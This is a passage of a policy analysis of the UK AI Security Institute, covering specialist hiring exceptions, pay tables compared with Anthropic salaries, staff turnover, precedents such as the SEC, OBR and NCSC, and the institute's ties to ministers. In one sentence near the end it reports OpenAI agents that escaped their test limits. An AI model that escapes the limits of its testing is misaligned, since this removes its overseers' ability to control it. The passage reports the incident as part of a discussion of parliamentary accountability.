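The 2010 act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that AISI had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. In response, the Commission piloted "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of job without open competition. Each candidate still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals. It later expanded the pilot,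 allowed DSIT more exceptions, and offered the same approach to other organisations.

Jade Leung, then AISI's technology chief, credited the process with letting AISI "compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. She and the Civil Service Commission were describing their own work, and the account has no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how long they stayed. Still, the case shows that an ordinary unit can hire without open competition under existing law.

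The exception's weakness is that the Commission intends such appointments to bring in specialists for a fixed period. That suits someone who wants two years in government, and in one advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months. But a researcher who wants a long career at AISI may need a more secure post.

AISI also exceeds the normal pay scale for technical staff by adding a "technical allowance" to their civil service base salary. The allowance can be almost half of the total. The table uses the figures in the AI Security Institute's advertisement, with pension amounts calculated from the institute's contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

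| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

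The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. If it did, AISI would contribute about £42,000 a year for a level 7 researcher, nearly twice as much as now.

The totals have also not changed. An earlier AISI advertisement, Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, offered the same £145,000 at level 7, with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A researcher at this level therefore gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but no extra salary, while prices rose.

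Ministers have allowed much higher pay for one post. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's job advert *Chief Research Officer* offered a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 to lead the institute's science, plus £66,631 in pension contributions at the lower salary. The job was in DSIT, so a ministry can evidently pay this much when it gets permission.

The exception looks odd beside other salaries. The chief research officer would share the leadership equally with a director, but the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* offered the director only £100,000 to £162,500. A few months earlier, DSIT had advertised a salary of up to £174,000 for a director general to oversee all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). DSIT also advertised a deputy director's post in an AI research unit at £81,000, less than AISI pays a level 4 researcher.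 Officials who manage people paid more than they are may accept this for a while, but it gives them a reason to oppose further exceptions.

Leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) still saw specialist pay as an unsolved problem. The job advert *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* offered £44,620 a year for someone to work on allowances, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", and to negotiate with DSIT and the rest of government. This work was a top priority for AISI's director and chief technical officer. AISI can therefore offer special pay inside a ministry, but it has to keep arguing for it.

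### Who stays and who leaves

By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, about half of its workforce. There seems to be no public figure for its turnover, so the evidence on departures is mostly about individuals.

Two of AISI's best-known researchers, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Yarin Gal, have left those posts. Irving had come from Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the institute his favourite job so far and says he was returning to California for family reasons and to start an AI alignment research non-profit. He planned to keep advising AISI. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Wallich, who helped develop AISI's training for civil servants, has also left and now runs a fellowship at the Constellation Institute, another non-profit.

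These cases suggest that some people leave for reasons a pay rise wouldn't address. They don't show how common this is, because people who join a developer for a much higher salary have less reason to write an essay about leaving.

### The pay gap for one researcher

Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist* offers £260,000 to £370,000 a year for a London post in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. AISI also researches alignment, so the two employers could easily want the same person. The comparison below uses AISI's level 7 and assumes that income tax and national insurance take 47% of each extra pound, as they do at these salaries in England.

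| | Bottom of Anthropic's range | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic salary | £260,000 | £315,000 | £370,000 |
| AISI level 7 salary | £145,000 | £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Difference before tax | £115,000 | £170,000 | £225,000 |
| Difference after tax | about £61,000 | about £90,000 | about £119,000 |
| Anthropic's salary as a multiple of AISI's | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

AISI's pension contribution narrows the gap a little, depending on what Anthropic contributes. But the comparison leaves out any Anthropic shares, which could be worth more than the salary. It also compares AISI's highest ordinary level with Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a post that the job site Built In labels "mid level" in its copy of the advertisement. Even AISI's chief research officer would earn less than the bottom of that post's salary range. Some other London research jobs pay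 far more. For example, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) pays up to £630,000.

AISI could afford to match some of these salaries. Paying 30 senior researchers an extra £170,000 each, plus employer's national insurance at 15%, would cost about £5.9 million a year, or 9% of its £66 million budget. The main obstacle is getting permission, because ministers would have to defend paying 30 public employees nearly twice as much as the prime minister, and other departments would ask for similar pay for their own specialists.

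Leaving the ministry doesn't guarantee higher pay, because an institute must also be able and willing to raise salaries. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is an independent charity with substantial public funding. In 2026 it advertised a post in AI security research at £45,505 to £51,465, well below the lowest salary on AISI's technical scale, though the jobs may differ in seniority.

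### Hiring in Washington and Brussels

The American institute started with much less. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in 2024. Its host, NIST, had some flexibility in pay and hiring. Since 1988 NIST has used a few wide pay bands instead of the federal government's many narrow grades, so a manager can offer a strong recruit a salary well above the minimum. But most of its staff are subject to the same salary ceiling as the general federal scale, just under $200,000. In late 2023 the federal personnel office also let agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of applicants. NIST can also borrow people from universities and non-profits, which helps when a specialist doesn't want to leave their employer permanently.

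CAISI's known staff losses seem to have had little to do with pay. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. Reports that month of large job cuts planned at NIST caused particular alarm about the institute because many of its staff were new, and federal employees have the weakest protection in their first year or two. The institute lost two directors in 2026, one of whom the government had fired.

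A researcher considering such a job has to weigh giving up a large salary for a post that might disappear. Organisational form could help with hiring, because a statute that protected the institute and its head would reduce that risk. It would help junior testers less, because they can lose their jobs to budget cuts even in an independent agency.

The EU's AI Office has more secure foundations but less flexible hiring. It employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents, and takes experts on loan from national governments. Many outside specialists have joined as contract agents, who can normally work for the Commission in that role for no more than six years. Candidates generally need EU citizenship and knowledge of two EU languages, which excludes many good engineers. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it launched the office in 2024, and had filled more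 than 125 posts by 2025. Only some of these staff test models, while the others include lawyers, economists and policy staff, and many came from existing Commission teams.

Japan's institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, the size of Britain's institute. The government has given no sign that it would need to move the institute to a different host organisation to hire them.

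### Regulators that set their own pay

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, is a company with powers from Parliament, funded by compulsory fees from firms. The Bank of England, which also supervises banks and insurers, is funded by levies and its own income. Their staff are not civil servants, and both set pay outside the civil service scale. The Bank's governor earns just under £500,000 a year, and the Authority's chief executive earns more than £400,000.

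A ministry would find it hard to pay these salaries, but both bodies still face pressure to keep pay down. Some of the Bank's support staff went on strike over a low pay offer in 2017, in the Bank's first strike in about 50 years. The Authority's staff held their first strike in 2022, after it changed their pay and ended most bonuses. A body that sets its own pay can still choose to keep it low, and the firms that fund a regulator are unlikely to campaign for it to spend more.

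An arm's-length AISI funded by a grant would need money from its sponsor department to raise salaries. Even if Parliament created a levy on developers, whether the institute could spend the proceeds on high salaries would be a separate decision.

The United States shows more clearly that a public body's freedom over pay need not depend on its organisational form. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress released several banking regulators from the general federal pay scale and told them to keep their pay broadly comparable with each other's. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury Department. It supervises national banks and charges them for its costs. The Federal Trade Commission is an independent agency, but most of its staff are on the general scale.

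The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has been an independent agency since 1934, but its staff stayed on the general federal pay scale until Congress exempted them in January 2002. Independence alone had not kept staff from leaving. The Government Accountability Office found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000, turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was about 15%, more than twice the rate for comparable federal jobs.

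The SEC was released from the pay scale before it had the money for higher salaries. The president's next budget initially left out their cost, and the SEC could only start paying them a few months later, after finding the funds. An AISI that is legally free to set pay but has a fixed grant could face the same problem.

### What higher pay does

Turnover fell at the SEC, but much of the fall came before the new salaries. The rate for the same professions had dropped to about 9% in 2001, before Congress acted. The technology boom had ended and private employers were making fewer offers. Comparing turnover before and after 2002 would therefore overstate the effect of higher pay.

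Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014), found a similar pattern in the published CVs of American banking regulators. More of them left for private jobs when the economy was strong, and the agencies had particular trouble keeping highly educated staff. Many of these regulators already worked for agencies outside the general pay scale. AISI is competing for staff during an AI boom, so a modest pay rise might not even stop departures from increasing.

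The best evidence on recruitment comes from an experiment in Mexico. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a government programme that was hiring people to work in poor communities. The programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were no less committed to public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. The paper estimates that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of willing workers by about 2%.

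The programme assigned wages at random, so something like the end of the technology boom cannot explain the results. But a third more pay for community workers is a much smaller change than doubling a researcher's salary in London, where the extra pay might attract different people.

In some jobs, higher pay puts off committed applicants. Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports an experiment in Uganda in which recruiters for village health worker jobs gave different villages different information about likely earnings. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged those who cared most about helping others, apparently because the job looked more commercial. This is probably less of a risk for AISI, because a salary of £200,000 would still be a sacrifice for many of the people it wants, and accepting it would still show commitment.

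Low pay can also harm the work itself. In *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (2010), Propper and Van Reenen studied English nurses, whose pay was nearly the same everywhere even though other local wages varied widely. Where outside wages were 10% higher, the death rate among patients admitted as emergencies with heart attacks was about 7% higher. Hospitals in expensive areas struggled to keep experienced permanent staff and relied more on temporary ones. Nursing is very different from testing AI models, but in both fields a fixed public salary, such as AISI's unchanged £145,000, becomes less competitive as outside pay rises.

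Rules about the jobs staff can take after leaving government also affect staffing. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, examines American federal employees, who face restrictions on moving to industry once their salary passes a threshold. An unusually large number earned just below it. In agencies with wide powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the paper estimates that 32% of regulators responded to the restrictions by giving up about 5% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold.

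The finding suggests that a promotion or pay rise at AISI could be less attractive if it makes a later move to a developer harder. Ministers asked the Civil Service Commission to review Britain's own rules on jobs after government, and in November 2026 the Commission recommended modernising them. An arm's-length body could write lighter restrictions into its contracts, but this would increase concern about staff with ties to developers.

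### Why people accept less

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays far less than developers do, so it must attract technical staff in other ways. It offers recruits early access to several developers' models, plenty of computing power, influence over government, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to make a product.

Access to models before release is the rarest of these attractions. A researcher at a developer sees that company's models in great depth but not its rivals', whereas AISI can compare models from several developers. This access depends on developers' cooperation and, as September 2026 showed, on the White House, whatever the institute's form.

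Access to computing power depends mostly on money. A ministry can buy it for an institute or give the institute time on a public supercomputer, and a sponsor department can do the same for an arm's-length body.

Public purpose matters to many recruits, and Irving's experience is relevant because he had senior roles at both a developer and AISI. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he valued would be easier inside a developer. *Reflections on AISI* calls this "a bad take". He argues that developers are better placed for work that needs full access to a model's internals or very large training runs, but that their safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies. He attributes some of AISI's value to its place in government and some to its being "an independent research org full of talented people", which in his view it already was inside DSIT. He also found that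 friction with government lessened over time, because the institute gained more freedom as it produced good results.

Freedom to publish is the hiring factor most clearly connected to an institute's legal form. AISI already advertises this freedom to recruits, but a statutory right to publish would make the offer more believable to a scientist who plans to stay for years. Parliament could probably give the same right to a unit within a department, though that would be unusual.

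Google DeepMind's recent staff losses suggest that scientists care about long-term research and freedom to publish even when they are already well paid. According to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, the company hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Former employees partly blamed its shift from long-term science to commercial products, and tighter rules on publishing may also have put people off. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that rivals' cash offers were another cause.

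AISI might therefore attract scientists who are unhappy with commercial research. However, most of the people leaving DeepMind went to other AI companies, with 25% joining Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. The Next Web argues that once every leading company can pay millions, only a sense of mission distinguishes them. Anthropic can offer both a mission and a high salary, so AISI can't rely on public purpose alone to attract staff.

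### Independence or an exemption?

Most of this evidence suggests that specific exemptions, rather than independence, lead to better hiring. AISI got its exemptions while it was part of DSIT, and the Comptroller's office can set its own pay even though it is part of the US Treasury. The SEC was independent for almost 70 years before it had any such freedom over pay.

An institute's legal form still has some effect on hiring and pay. A non-departmental public body is outside the rules on open competition and nationality by default, so it would not need exceptions that could later be withdrawn. AISI, by contrast, depends on a regulator's continuing approval and on officials' willingness to keep paying allowances. If Parliament wrote pay freedom into an act, a future minister would find it harder to withdraw. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose founding act gives it unusual freedom,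 is a British precedent.

AISI could lose some staff if it moved to arm's-length status. Existing staff would probably keep their main terms, but some civil servants might prefer to stay in a department where they could change jobs easily. Policy staff can now often join AISI on loan from elsewhere in government, while people from approved non-departmental bodies need a secondment, a more formal arrangement between two employers. Technical staff who came from industry would probably care less about how easily they could move around government.

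A minister who wanted only to improve hiring should therefore start with the pay ceiling and the fixed terms. Both could change without legislation, and the chief research officer's job has already been advertised at a salary above the ceiling. If ministers instead made AISI an arm's-length body under the ordinary pay guidance, a level 7 researcher could move to the new body and still earn £145,000.

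## What an institute gains from being close to ministers

AISI could also lose some advantages by leaving the Cabinet Office. An institute that works for ministers can use their political support, see government secrets, and put a finding in front of the prime minister within a day. It can get money and change direction quickly. Many people also think elected politicians should be in charge of anything that affects public safety.

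### The prime minister's backing in 2023

The taskforce that became AISI had Rishi Sunak's personal support. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The AI taskforce's chair reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. In June 2023, before the taskforce had a chair, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give it access to their models.

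Six days after the Bletchley Park summit ended, Matt Clifford and Emran Mian described to MPs what this support had achieved. Clifford had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Mian, who also worked on it, was the senior official for digital technology at DSIT. Their account is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

The first benefit was money. Mian said the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to continue that level of funding until the end of the decade. The Treasury normally fixes budgets only a few years at a time, so this was an unusual promise for a unit only months old. Later governments have kept the promise so far, since AISI's £66 million a year is more than the £50 million Mian described.

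The institute gained computing power the same way. It got priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had announced two months before it published the institute's founding document.

On the summit's second day, Sunak also chaired a session on testing with a group of friendly governments and nine companies. Seven had already made safety commitments at the White House, and the others were France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The head of a small public body could hardly have assembled that meeting. Companies accept a prime minister's invitation partly because they want other things from the government.

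But the agreement that Sunak's backing had secured was not binding, and Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Five months after Sunak's announcement, officials were still negotiating the detailed access agreements with the first three developers, because the documents had to deal with commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The following spring, MPs were still hearing that some developers had not provided models for pre-deployment testing.

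Political backing can also end suddenly. The government broke up the Vaccine Taskforce in 2022. In August 2024 Keir Starmer's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced under Rishi Sunak, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived a year later. AISI came through the change of government well, but no law protected it.

A prime minister could give the same support to an arm's-length body, but would probably have less reason to, with less say in its work and less credit for it.

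### Tests that need secret knowledge

Clifford told the MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no major rival at the time, and he expected competition to make companies hurry. Any outside tester can help with that problem. His other concern, which also appears in AISI's founding document, was that companies know too little about the most extreme threats, and helping with that requires access to government secrets.

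If a model gives instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, a biologist can check whether they are correct. Someone who has studied past weapons programmes may also know which steps people failed at even with correct instructions, and so whether the model's help makes much difference. Questions about those steps would help an attacker, so the tester has to keep the questions secret, even from the developer. Clifford said AISI's early agreements therefore provided "logging-free access", which meant the companies would not use AISI's inputs in future models.

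Other tests need less secret knowledge. The table uses the government partners that Kyle named in his February 2025 letter.

| Subject of the test | What government knowledge can add | AISI's main partner in government |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Which steps are hardest for an attacker | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Cyber attacks | What hostile states and criminals can already do | National Cyber Security Centre |
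| Fraud and child sexual abuse | How offenders work, and what evidence police have | Home Office |
| Loss of control | Very little | None in particular |

The defence laboratory helps the AI Security Institute (AISI) assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning those with both peaceful and military uses. AISI has also published joint work with the cyber security centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

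A body outside a ministry can do secret work too. The defence laboratory is an executive agency, which is one form of arm's-length body. AWE, which designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads, became a non-departmental public body in 2021. Private defence companies also hold secret information at government-approved sites. An arm's-length AISI could therefore keep its vetted staff and partners.

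AISI might lose some convenience if it moved to arm's length from ministers. At present, an AISI scientist with a worrying result can consult a colleague elsewhere in government without much formality. Two separate organisations would need a written agreement about who could see what, and the intelligence agencies might take a while to trust the new arrangement. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) is a limited precedent for such a move, because the Ministry of Defence owns it and is its main customer.

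Intelligence sharing is harder to reconcile with the freedom to publish. A right to publish test results without a minister's permission would be one of the main benefits of independence, but an intelligence agency might share less with a body that had this right. An exception for secret material would reassure the agency, but ministers or officials could also use it to stop an embarrassing report unless the act defined it narrowly.

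### Getting findings heard

A tester's warning is useful only if someone acts on it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as a possible model for bringing technical expertise into government decisions, when many governments depend on companies to regulate themselves.

In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that finding alongside a warning from ministers to British companies. In *AI cyber threats*, the technology secretary and the security minister (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) told business leaders that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. The ministers could reach far more companies than AISI could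 have with a blog post.

The most striking example is a four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that developers were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, and whether it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

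The next day Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, and his office published the letter that afternoon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that at the same time he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries could use its expertise. Very few public bodies can get a prime minister to present their concerns to Parliament within a day.

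However, the letter may not have changed Burnham's mind. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. He told the committee that his intervention had come from those conversations, other leaders and AISI. The letter is good evidence that AISI can get the prime minister's attention when he is already interested in the subject.

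It also shows how a politician can alter a finding by passing it on. After reading the first passage, Burnham said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, this is Burnham's own comment, not part of the quotation, but The Straits Times attributed it to AISI's letter. The directors had stressed their uncertainty, but some readers would have thought AISI had made a firmer claim. Publishing the full letter the same day was the right way to limit the damage.

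Arm's-length bodies have other ways to get ministers' attention. The Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that advises on cutting emissions, reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress. Ministers have to reply by a fixed date, even if the prime minister has lost interest in the subject. But they don't have to agree, and an annual report is too slow for an urgent warning.

AISI's letter was also fairly easy for Burnham to welcome because it supported his plans for the G20. A harder test would be a letter telling him that a model the civil service relied on was unsafe, or that voluntary testing had failed, but there is no public example of AISI sending one.

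### Jade Leung's two roles

AISI can also influence ministers through people who work for both. While Jade Leung was both AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser, a finding could reach him without passing through several layers of officials. In her newer roles, as AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser, she knows AISI's results and works alongside the officials who promote the use of AI, so she can raise a security problem before they commit to a plan.

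The same arrangement can blur the institute's purpose. When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new jobs, Narayan credited her with building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Someone who does all this has to weigh the risks of AI against its economic benefits, which is normally a minister's job.

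A link that depends on one person is also fragile. Leung gave up her full-time roles because of personal circumstances, and she was taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course", but that person may have no connection with AISI.

An institute does not have to be in a ministry to have a link to ministers. In 2025 Matt Clifford advised Starmer on AI while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a statutory arm's-length body.

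### Speed and money

Sunak's government went from announcing the taskforce to launching the institute in about seven months. Setting it up by an act of Parliament would have taken much longer. In March 2020, the government announced money for what became the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It introduced a bill in March 2021 and got it through Parliament in February 2022. The agency formally came into existence in January 2023, almost 23 months after the bill was introduced. The peer Lionel Tarassenko has equated a year with three generations of leading AI models, which would make that delay nearly six generations. England's health investigators waited even longer for their new statutory body, which opened in 2023 after ministers published a draft bill in 2017.

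Parliament would be unlikely to treat a bill to change the status of an institute that already works well as urgent. It can move quickly in an emergency, as when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week.

This argument was much stronger in 2023, when Britain had no institute. AISI could now continue testing as a government unit while Parliament debated a bill, so slow legislation would delay its independence but not its work. The main drawbacks would be the demands on its managers' time and some uncertainty for staff.

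Ministers can also redirect an institute more quickly when it is close to them, for better or worse, as Kyle did when he added the criminal misuse team and dropped bias from the institute's work. An arm's-length board might have wanted extra money before adding the team.

AISI has done well financially. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. Spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year, about 60% of the institute's current budget. AISI's minister attends Cabinet and the institute's work matters to the prime minister, which must help when the Treasury chooses between requests.

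Arm's-length bodies can get large budgets too. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency started with a commitment of £800 million, so the government's interest in a subject may matter more than whether the body is inside a department. A sponsor minister can argue for an arm's-length body as Narayan does for AISI, although ministers may argue harder for teams they run themselves.

The Treasury's announcement also shows a disadvantage of being part of a larger government programme. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. AISI doesn't run the lab or receive the credits, but it tests both companies' models and belongs to the government that is accepting their gift. An arm's-length AISI would be further from that gift, although its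 sponsor department might still be involved.

### Who should decide about public risk?

The democratic objection to independence is that voters can remove a prime minister but not the director of an institute. If a dangerous model causes a disaster, somebody should have to explain to the public why the government didn't act. Sunak made a related argument when he told The Star that checking AI companies was "the job of democratic institutions". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants the government to decide which risks society should accept.

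MPs use the present arrangement to question ministers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic withholding its latest model from AISI. A House of Commons letter shows that the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan the same month about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits. If AISI were at arm's length, ministers could tell MPs to put more of their questions to its chief executive.

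That would sometimes be an improvement. A minister had already refused in January to tell Parliament which developers were giving AISI early access, and the business committee had waited months for a meeting with AISI's director. Having a minister answer for an institute doesn't guarantee useful answers. Most arm's-length bodies also still have a minister who answers for them, and a committee can question their leaders directly.

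The best reply to the objection is that testing a model and publishing the result are different from deciding what risk is acceptable. AISI might find that a model helped beginners complete eight of ten steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, but someone else would have to decide whether eight was too many and whether to stop the release. The Office for National Statistics similarly measures unemployment without deciding how much is acceptable.

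This distinction works less well for the choice of what to test. Dropping bias in 2025 was a decision about which harms mattered most, and Kyle had to defend it to MPs. An unelected board could have made the same decision with less scrutiny. Publishing can also increase public risk directly, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards may help someone do it.

Britain also has no agreed definition of acceptable harm from advanced AI, which is the first gap the business committee identifies. Until ministers supply one, AISI has to judge for itself whether to call a result serious or reassuring, and readers may take its description as the official view of what is safe. This happens whether AISI is inside or outside a department. It would be more democratic for ministers to set thresholds for acceptable harm in public and let the institute report whether a model had crossed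 them.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to let an unelected institute decide alone which models the public may use, but not a good one for letting ministers control how it tests models or what it reports.

Narayan argued in his October speech that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Early laws protecting children in mills, he said, had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. His example also partly supports independence, because an act of Parliament created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills. Their successors work for the Health and Safety Executive, a non-departmental public body.

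### The drive against arm's-length bodies

British ministers have been trying to reduce the number of arm's-length bodies since 2025. That March, Starmer announced the abolition of NHS England, the body that managed the health service in England, saying he wanted to bring the service back under democratic control. In April the Cabinet Office minister, Pat McFadden, ordered a review of more than 300 arm's-length bodies. Departments had to justify keeping each one or else close it, merge it with another or take over its work.

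Ministers had already stopped repeating the promise of independence for AISI before Starmer announced his drive to close public bodies, so the drive probably wasn't the original reason they dropped it. But it would have made the promise harder to revive, because a technology secretary would have had to ask the Cabinet Office and the Treasury for a new public body while other ministers were under pressure to close theirs.

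AISI would still have had a reasonable case for arm's-length status. Since 2010 the Cabinet Office has used three tests to decide whether a function should be at arm's length: whether it is technical and needs outside expertise, whether it requires political impartiality, and whether someone independent of ministers needs to establish the facts. A function normally has to pass only one. Testing AI models clearly passes the first and arguably passes the other two. That is a stronger case than the one for running the Government Car Service, one of the jobs that ministers gave to a new arm's-length body in July 2026.

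## Designs between a ministry unit and an independent body

Ministers can protect one part of a public body's work without making the whole body independent. Five British bodies have legal or practical protection for something AISI needs, such as freedom to give an unwelcome opinion or to pay specialists well, though the protection had drawbacks in each case.

### Advice and forecasts

The Tony Blair Institute suggested the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The guardian advises on how health and care services in England should use patients' confidential information. A 2018 act lets the guardian publish guidance that the services must "have regard to", which means they must consider it but can depart from it with good reason. A separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data protection law.

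One of the guardian's best-known interventions concerned an AI developer, Google's DeepMind. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that detects kidney injury. In February 2017 the guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, told the trust she thought it had used an inappropriate legal basis for sharing records to test the app. That July the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. Caldicott's opinion carried weight even though her office had no statutory footing until 2019, but only the commissioner could enforce the law.

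The act protects the guardian's advice better than the guardian's position, because the health secretary appoints the guardian and the office depends on the health department for money. The model also suits AISI less well than the Tony Blair Institute implied. A guardian can form an opinion with a few staff and no laboratory, whereas AISI needs engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models. Britain also has no regulator responsible for acting on AISI's findings.

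The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a closer match, because it does technical work that can embarrass the government and it needs the government's help to do it. It produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. Until 2010 the Treasury made these itself, and chancellors had an obvious reason to prefer optimistic ones. The OBR is a non-departmental public body that the Treasury sponsors, and an act of 2011 protects its judgement with four rules:

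- The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee.
- It has complete discretion over how it does its job, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial.
- It has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and officials must explain that information if it asks.
- It has to base its forecasts on the government's current policies and can't assess alternatives, which keeps it out of arguments between parties.

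The OBR still works closely with ministries. Its staff are civil servants, and officials elsewhere in government do much of the detailed modelling. Before a budget it sends the Treasury several drafts in confidence, which gives ministers a chance to press for a more favourable forecast. To reassure outsiders, the OBR publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers. AISI could publish a similar log now, without legislation or a change of status.

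Independence did not ensure that ministers would consult the OBR. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs rose sharply. In 2024 Parliament passed a further act to stop chancellors from bypassing the OBR before major tax and spending announcements. An act could similarly require ministers to get AISI's assessment before the civil service adopted a new model.

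The OBR also had to protect its own confidential information. In November 2025 it accidentally made its budget report available online before the chancellor's speech. It ran its own website, partly to show its independence from government, and had not secured it properly. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within days. An independent AISI would have to protect information that stays valuable for much longer than a budget report, perhaps with less computer security support from its department.

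A right to information like the OBR's would help AISI less than it helps the OBR. The OBR's right covers information the government holds. A similar right could give AISI access to files on cyber attacks or past weapons programmes, but developers would still decide whether to share their models.

### A technical authority inside GCHQ

The National Cyber Security Centre has no legal independence from ministers, but companies report break-ins to it and follow its advice. It has no act of its own and is part of GCHQ, whose functions Parliament set out in the Intelligence Services Act 1994. This design protects secrets well, since the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ. It also lets the centre's staff use intelligence about attackers when they advise companies.

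The centre has also addressed companies' fear of regulators. A company that has lost its customers' data may hesitate to tell any official body, because the Information Commissioner can fine it. In 2023 the centre and the commissioner signed a public agreement that the centre would not pass on what a company had told it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. Because this protection rests on an agreement between two public bodies, AISI could make the same agreement with any future AI regulator while still in the Cabinet Office, though it would need an exception for serious danger.

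AISI would find hiring harder if it copied the rest of the design. GCHQ generally requires British citizenship and the highest level of vetting, whereas AISI can recruit technical staff of almost any nationality. The cyber centre partly makes up for this by borrowing specialists from companies, which keep paying their salaries. AISI could hardly do the same, because a developer such as OpenAI would then be paying the people who test its models.

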